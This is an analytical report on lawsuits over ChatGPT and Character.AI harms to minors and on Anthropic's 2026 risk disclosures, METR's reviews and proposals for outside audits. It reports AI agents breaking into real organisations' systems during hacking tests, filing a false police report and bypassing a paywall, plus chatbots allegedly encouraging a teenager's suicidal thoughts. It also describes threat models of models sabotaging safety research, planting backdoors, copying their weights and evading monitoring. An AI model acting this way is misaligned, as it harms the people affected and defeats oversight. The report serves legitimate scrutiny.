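The most measurable promise in Florida's complaint is OpenAI's July 2023 commitment to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. Citing The New Yorker, Florida alleges that the team received 1–2%. OpenAI had allowed four years for the work but dissolved the team in less than one. That is good evidence about the company's priorities, but the promise probably influenced few consumers.

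### Florida's deception law and the remedies

Florida relies mainly on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, whose definition of deception closely follows the FTC's test. The state alleges that OpenAI misled consumers by claiming that ChatGPT is safe, adequately safety-tested and able to handle complex tasks, by giving it human characteristics, and by failing to warn of its dangers. The allegation about human characteristics looks the weakest, since most adults know that a chatbot isn't a person even if its replies use "I". That allegation is more plausible for young children.

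The act also prohibits unfair practices, and Florida cites the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in its claim under that provision. That federal law requires parental consent when an online service knowingly collects personal information from children under 13. Florida alleges that OpenAI knows such children use ChatGPT and collects their data anyway.

A company that wilfully breaks the Florida act faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, four times what California is seeking from each defendant under its own consumer law. A violation counts as wilful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Florida can collect penalties without proving what Altman believed.

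The other claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The complaint asks the court to:

- prohibit OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them;
- stop it collecting data from children under 13 without notice and parental consent;
- award civil penalties and damages, including punitive damages.

In September the state asked for much more, moving for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face attack and an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. Those incidents are relevant to whether OpenAI can control its models, but they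 provide little evidence about whether a LinkedIn post misled parents in Florida.

Uthmeier's summary of his demands began with "Stop calling it safe". OpenAI could meet that demand by rewriting its advertising, but the injunction would change what the company can build and whom it can serve.

### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI told PYMNTS that minors need significant protection and that it was "committed to getting this right" (*Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*). The office of Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier was conducting a criminal investigation of the company, separate from the lawsuit.

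The complaint describes several violent crimes whose alleged perpetrators had consulted ChatGPT, including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. According to *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company concealed serious risks*, OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged the alleged gunmen in two of the shootings to seek real-world support. This could be true and still not answer the allegation, because a chatbot can recommend help and answer dangerous questions in the same conversation.

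In September, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Walker and Lotz that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". He later criticized California's lawsuit on similar grounds.

OpenAI and Florida spent the summer disputing which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it from Highlands County to federal court, arguing that it raised federal questions, although the complaint expressly made no federal claim, as WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

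The federal court sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court in September. It held that the state consumer claims' reliance on a breach of federal law was not enough to give it jurisdiction, Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the suit as under deliberation. There appears to have been no ruling on the injunction by early December.

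### Raine v. OpenAI and the rules on self-harm

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that over several months ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Florida's complaint repeats their allegations by citing their lawsuit, so it adds no independent evidence about his death.

In October 2025 the family amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct rather than recklessness. Much of their new evidence came from successive public versions of OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, which the company has published since May 2024 as the Model Spec.

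| Version | Instructions on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines, as the family quotes them | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources; do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| Model Spec, February 2025 | Take "extra care in risky situations" and try to prevent imminent harm; the family says OpenAI removed suicide from its list of disallowed content |

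The family infers intent from the order and timing of these changes. OpenAI had a rule to end the conversation, but days before launching GPT-4o, it replaced that rule with one to keep the conversation going. It revised the rules again two months before Adam died. By the family's count, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to about 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The family concludes that OpenAI considered this exact danger and chose to keep users engaged.

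The rules are strong evidence that OpenAI foresaw that some users would be suicidal, since it wrote instructions for responding to them, but much weaker evidence of its motive. A flat refusal can make someone in crisis feel rejected, and crisis counsellors generally try to keep people talking. OpenAI could have chosen the 2024 wording to follow that practice, to lengthen conversations, or both. The rise in Adam's use doesn't establish the motive either, because his condition may have been worsening for other reasons.

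The Model Spec also continued to forbid encouraging or enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT wrote what the family alleges, it broke OpenAI's rules, and the fault may lie more in the model's training than in the wording of the rules. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If the company knew this before April 2025, the family would have a good case that it was reckless, even without evidence that it wanted to keep vulnerable users talking.

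### The defence that the user broke the terms

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had at least contributed to his death. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts had begun before he used it.

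The word "unforeseeable" is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's public statements. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT was supposed to keep talking to such people, while some of the same conversations counted as violations under the terms of use.

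The argument about parental permission has a similar weakness. OpenAI allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT but did not check whether their parents had agreed. It has since advertised the product as helping to keep teenagers safe by default, which seems inconsistent with considering them unauthorised users. It introduced parental controls only after Adam's death, but courts often refuse to treat a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence.

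Defendants routinely plead every available defence because they may lose the ones they leave out, so OpenAI may intend to blame Adam less than its list of alleged misuses suggests. Its argument about causation is more substantial. A jury could find that the chatbot responded badly and still doubt that it caused his death. The 100 referrals to help would support that argument, but how much depends on what else ChatGPT wrote in the same conversations.

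### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after becoming attached to one of the company's chatbots. The company had promoted "AIs that feel alive" and chatbots that could "hear you, understand you, and remember you". The app also displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up.

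In court, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. It compared the chatbots' conversations to the dialogue of video game characters and asserted its users' right to receive that output.

Judge Anne Conway rejected the argument in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but said it had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech. She also allowed product liability claims over the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

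The company marketed a companion that understood its user, but in its legal argument it likened that companion to scripted entertainment. These positions do not directly contradict each other, since people find companionship in novels too. Describing the output as expression also carries a risk, because if the words are the company's own expression, it is harder for the company to disclaim responsibility for them.

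In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. They did not disclose the terms. Because of the settlement, no jury heard her case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on speech.

OpenAI also faces private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment cannot protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

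OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT but denies that it is a product. In liability law, "product" has traditionally meant physical goods, and courts disagree about whether software counts. Florida's claims of defective design also depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. Judge Conway's ruling helps the state but does not bind its courts.

Character.AI stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Futurism reported that the company, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said that the service would continue and that users' data would transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of those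 under 18.

Its adult users had confided in a product marketed as able to remember them, and their conversations became part of a bankruptcy sale. Bankruptcy also pauses most private lawsuits against a company. States can generally continue cases that enforce consumer protection law, but they have to seek any money alongside the other creditors.

### The FTC's orders to chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel written answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders asked how each company:

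- makes money from users' engagement;
- develops and approves its characters;
- tests for harm before and after release, and reduces it, especially for children;
- informs users and parents about risks and the intended audience;
- enforces its own terms, including age limits;
- uses or shares personal information from conversations.

The question about enforcing terms is directly relevant to OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, because a company that never enforced its rule on parental permission would struggle to blame a teenager for breaking it.

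The FTC does not appear to have published any findings as of early December 2026. Its earlier study of social media and video streaming companies took almost four years, from orders in December 2020 to a report in September 2024. The answers are mostly confidential, though the agency can use what it learns to open an investigation.

### What court discovery can reveal

Florida's complaint shows how little a plaintiff may know before discovery. The state claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and makes every other allegation "upon information and belief". For some of its best inside evidence, the complaint quotes Greg Brockman's private notes, a deposition of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and testimony by a former board member, all of which became public through a separate lawsuit, *Musk v. OpenAI*.

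Public trackers can archive each version of the Model Spec and show exactly what changed. They cannot see why. Discovery lets the Raine family ask for:

- drafts of the rules on self-harm, with the comments of the people who approved them;
- tests of how ChatGPT behaved in long conversations, with dates showing when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weakened;
- experiments measuring whether a change in the chatbot's tone kept users talking for longer;
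- moderation records. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and the records could show whether anyone saw the flags and what the company had designed the system to do next.

Lawyers can also question employees under oath about these documents, a kind of questioning that a company's press office never has to face. In Florida's case, the people who approved the words "safe by default" might have to explain what they knew about age checks at the time.

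The public may see little of this evidence. Judges often let companies keep internal documents confidential, and OpenAI filed Adam's chat transcripts under seal. A settlement can also end a case before a trial makes the evidence public, as it did in Garcia's.

Discovery is also hard on plaintiffs. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial. The family's lawyers called the request harassment, though a defendant can have a legitimate reason to look for witnesses who knew him. Requests like this may deter other bereaved parents from suing.

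## Anthropic's statements about risk to the public, investors and an outside reviewer

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic told the public that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. METR, an AI safety evaluator, then read the internal version of the report and agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it weak. In October, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

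### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's models as they stood on 15 July. The two most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic does not plan to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published the report on 14 August and raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low in February to low.

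The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It expressly does not adopt the definition in SB 53, which starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. A low rating in Anthropic's sense is therefore little evidence about the risk of an accident that kills a few hundred people.

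Anthropic worries most that a model with access to important systems could tamper with them and make a later catastrophe more likely. The model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide a backdoor in code for future models to use, or copy its weights to outside computers. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds and assesses how much harm each could do and whether Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

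| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's estimate | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe across most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic has the least confidence in its safeguards against the worst kind of misalignment, so its argument depends on its models not having that kind. It argues that they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade tests and monitoring without leaving evidence. If that is right, Anthropic's finding of no severe misalignment is reassuring, but a deceptive model with these capabilities would produce the same finding. Anthropic listed this possibility among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models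 recognise tests more often than it believes.

The report also left out some important evidence. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test. The actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had not yet reviewed those transcripts when it published its rating ten days after the disclosure. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so ordinary customers would not have seen the same behaviour. But the test was relevant to the Risk Report, which was about what the model might do inside organisations that give it wide access.

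The Next Web thought a different disclosure was more serious. Anthropic itself disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors. In February 2026, during this gap, Anthropic listed the filters among its protections and relied on them when it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

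### METR's review of the report

METR published its review on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was more thorough, as the evaluators had access to unredacted drafts, written answers from Anthropic and interviews with its staff.

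Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This makes the low rating less useful for predicting future risk, because capability limits disappear when the company trains a better model, which a good monitoring system might still contain.

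METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, but doing so made its monitoring look better to the public than it did to METR.

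Anthropic's case that safeguards would catch known misalignment depends heavily on that monitoring. METR could warn readers that the hidden examples were evidence against this, but readers could not judge the examples for themselves.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

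In March, METR (2026) had also questioned how far Anthropic could trust its alignment tests when models may realise they are being tested. Outside review has so far supported Anthropic's ratings more than its arguments for them. This is somewhat reassuring about the models it has already built, but weak arguments may lead it to the wrong rating for a future model.

### The registration statement

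Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June and filed the public version on 26 October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the risk warnings fill about 94 of its roughly 300 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. But the quantum computer maker Quantinuum used 50,400, so length alone is poor evidence of unusual danger.

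The content is more unusual. Nolan quotes a warning that misaligned systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Anthropic also told investors that:

- its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in future models;
- the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result";
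- a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate".

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) also reports a warning that additional safety testing could hurt the company's competitive position. This is uncomfortable for a safety-focused company to tell its future owners, because it gives them a financial reason to want less testing.

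Before the filing became public, the commentary site The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in business terms such as liability and reputational harm, because securities law exists to warn people that they might lose money. This was partly right. Anthropic named existential risk directly, but it also used business terms when it warned shareholders that a disaster could cost the company more than its insurance would pay. In that case, Anthropic and its insurers might be unable to compensate victims.

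*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that Anthropic has promised some uncapped indemnities and that its insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The filing also discloses an investigative demand from the FTC.

### Whether the accounts are consistent

The three documents do not contradict each other on the size of the risk. Anthropic rated particular models on a particular date, while the registration statement covers whatever the company and its competitors might build later. An unlikely disaster could also cause losses that no insurer could pay. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, but that estimate is about the technology's whole future, not Mythos 5.

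They fit together less well on how much anyone can know.

| Document | Danger | Ability to detect misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, August | Low for the models of July 2026 | Good enough to support the rating, with stated limitations |
| METR's review, October | Probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough | Not good enough to rule out misalignment confidently |
| Registration statement, October | Possibly catastrophic or existential in future | May decline as models get better at concealment |

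A member of the public who saw only the rating would be more confident than a careful investor. This is mostly a difference of emphasis, because Anthropic did include limitations in the Risk Report. But the rating's reliability depends on measurements that the company warned investors might get worse.

The difference in emphasis is consistent with the company's incentives. A company can owe shareholders money for omitting a material risk from a registration statement, but warning about something that never happens does it little harm, so its lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers and describe them in strong terms. In a public safety report, a company has an incentive to rate the risk low, because a high rating would lead people to ask why it was still releasing models. In February Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test",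 which would have been hard to defend alongside a high risk rating.

Anthropic's leaders had given similar warnings for years without any securities lawyer requiring it, so legal caution can't explain all of them. Some critics suspect the warnings also serve as advertising, because calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful. An investor can reasonably read the registration statement as a list of what might go wrong, and the Risk Report as the company's strongest argument that those things haven't happened.

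Anthropic's statements to Congress were more clearly inconsistent. In four hacking tests, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly set up the tests with a connection to the internet. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces complaints by Encode's Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic's letter to Congress described such incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

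Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a less flattering explanation on 31 August. The company blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model can have those faults without having "misaligned goals" in the strict sense, so the letter might be technically defensible. But a legislator who read the letter would probably have concluded that the model itself had behaved acceptably.

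Amodei replied to Calvin that some of the examples on his list "were mistakes by Anthropic". He argued that the company's costly decisions in favour of safety, such as its strict filters on biology, far outweighed those mistakes.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI used the industry's own warnings against it and want a court to block further development of the most advanced models.

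Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that five AI developers' warnings about their technology are true, unlike California's suit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company's assurances were false. The nonprofits that filed the complaint say the developers are violating the Unfair Competition Law by continuing to develop technology that they admit could kill everyone and that they do not fully understand and cannot reliably control.

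Their quotations vary widely in strength. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" is recent and specific, and a Google DeepMind paper discusses harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Sam Altman's remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world dates from 2015, and Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014. The evidence against Meta is weaker, since the complaint quotes Mark Zuckerberg only as acknowledging "many important concerns", including about misuse and human control.

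The complaint also cites Anthropic's insurance warning as stated "just this week", in the second amendment to its registration statement, dated 10 November. The same warning was already in the version that became public in October.

The actions of AI agents are better evidence for the plaintiffs. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Irreplaceable Education Fund cites press reports that agents tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to obtain Georgia's vote count data. These incidents support the claim that the companies cannot reliably control their models, but they were far less serious than the catastrophes on which the request for a halt depends.

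The suit faces several legal obstacles:

- The nonprofits have to show that they lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let an organisation meet this test by showing that it had diverted staff time to counter the defendant's practice. Campaign groups could try the same argument, but money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.
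- A forecast that AI in general might go badly does not admit that a particular company's conduct is unfair today.
- California courts can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex questions of policy. The legislature has already regulated frontier developers through SB 53 and did not forbid them to build new models, so a judge may be reluctant to go further.
- An order would bind only the five defendants. Developers elsewhere could continue, which is also Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone.

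Defendants in California have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so none of the five had to answer in court by early December.

Even if the suit fails, it may make companies more guarded in their warnings. Listed companies must still describe material risks to investors, but executives do not have to give a probability of disaster in interviews.

### Access, publication and independence

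Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that it had made significant progress, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The alternative is an outside review, in which a body the company doesn't control examines its safety claim. Anthropic's experience with METR in 2026 gives a fair idea of what such a review requires.

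Reviewers first need access to more than the company's own summary. In September Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic and called on other developers to do the same. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that on 15 October the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, along with company hardware and workspace. The October review of the Risk Report began before that arrangement and did not benefit from it.

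Just preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three break-ins. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that its search had missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

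Giving outside reviewers access helps the public less if they cannot publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible concern for this subject. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence removed, but readers still have to trust its judgement about material they cannot see.

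With the deeper access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down.

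Independence is the hardest requirement to meet. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors must follow much stricter rules on conflicts of interest.

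Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR has repeatedly and publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. The point about authority is stronger, because although Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, could also have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

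### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Reviewers also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

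The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

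Both accounts could be partly right. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and an employee who works with an outside evaluator might share more than the company authorised. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened without seeing OpenAI's policies and the messages. Either way, other employees now know that contact with an evaluator can lead to dismissal, and they may tell evaluators less. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 would not clearly help them, because METR is not one of the recipients the law covers.

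### Mandatory audits and signed certification

A law could give outside reviewers the access that companies now grant voluntarily. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* calls for an independent regulator and compares it to the US nuclear regulator, which can inspect facilities and see proprietary information. An AI regulator with similar powers could demand the examples that Anthropic withheld from its public report, and no company could end its access. It would also need staff who understand the models as well as the developers do, but developers can usually pay such people more.

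Signed certification would put the responsibility on a named executive. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a senior officer of each covered developer to sign an annual statement of compliance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American securities law, already sets a stricter requirement. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify its annual and quarterly reports, and an executive who knowingly signs a false certification of the financial reports can go to prison for up to ten years.

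A comparable rule for safety would work best for simple factual claims. An executive who had to certify that a filter ran on all traffic, or that monitors covered every hacking test, would have a strong personal reason to ask the staff first. Asking might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters or in OpenAI's monitoring much earlier. Certification would be less useful for a claim like "the risk is low". An executive could sign that in good faith and still be wrong because, as METR found, the company's methods might not detect a higher risk.
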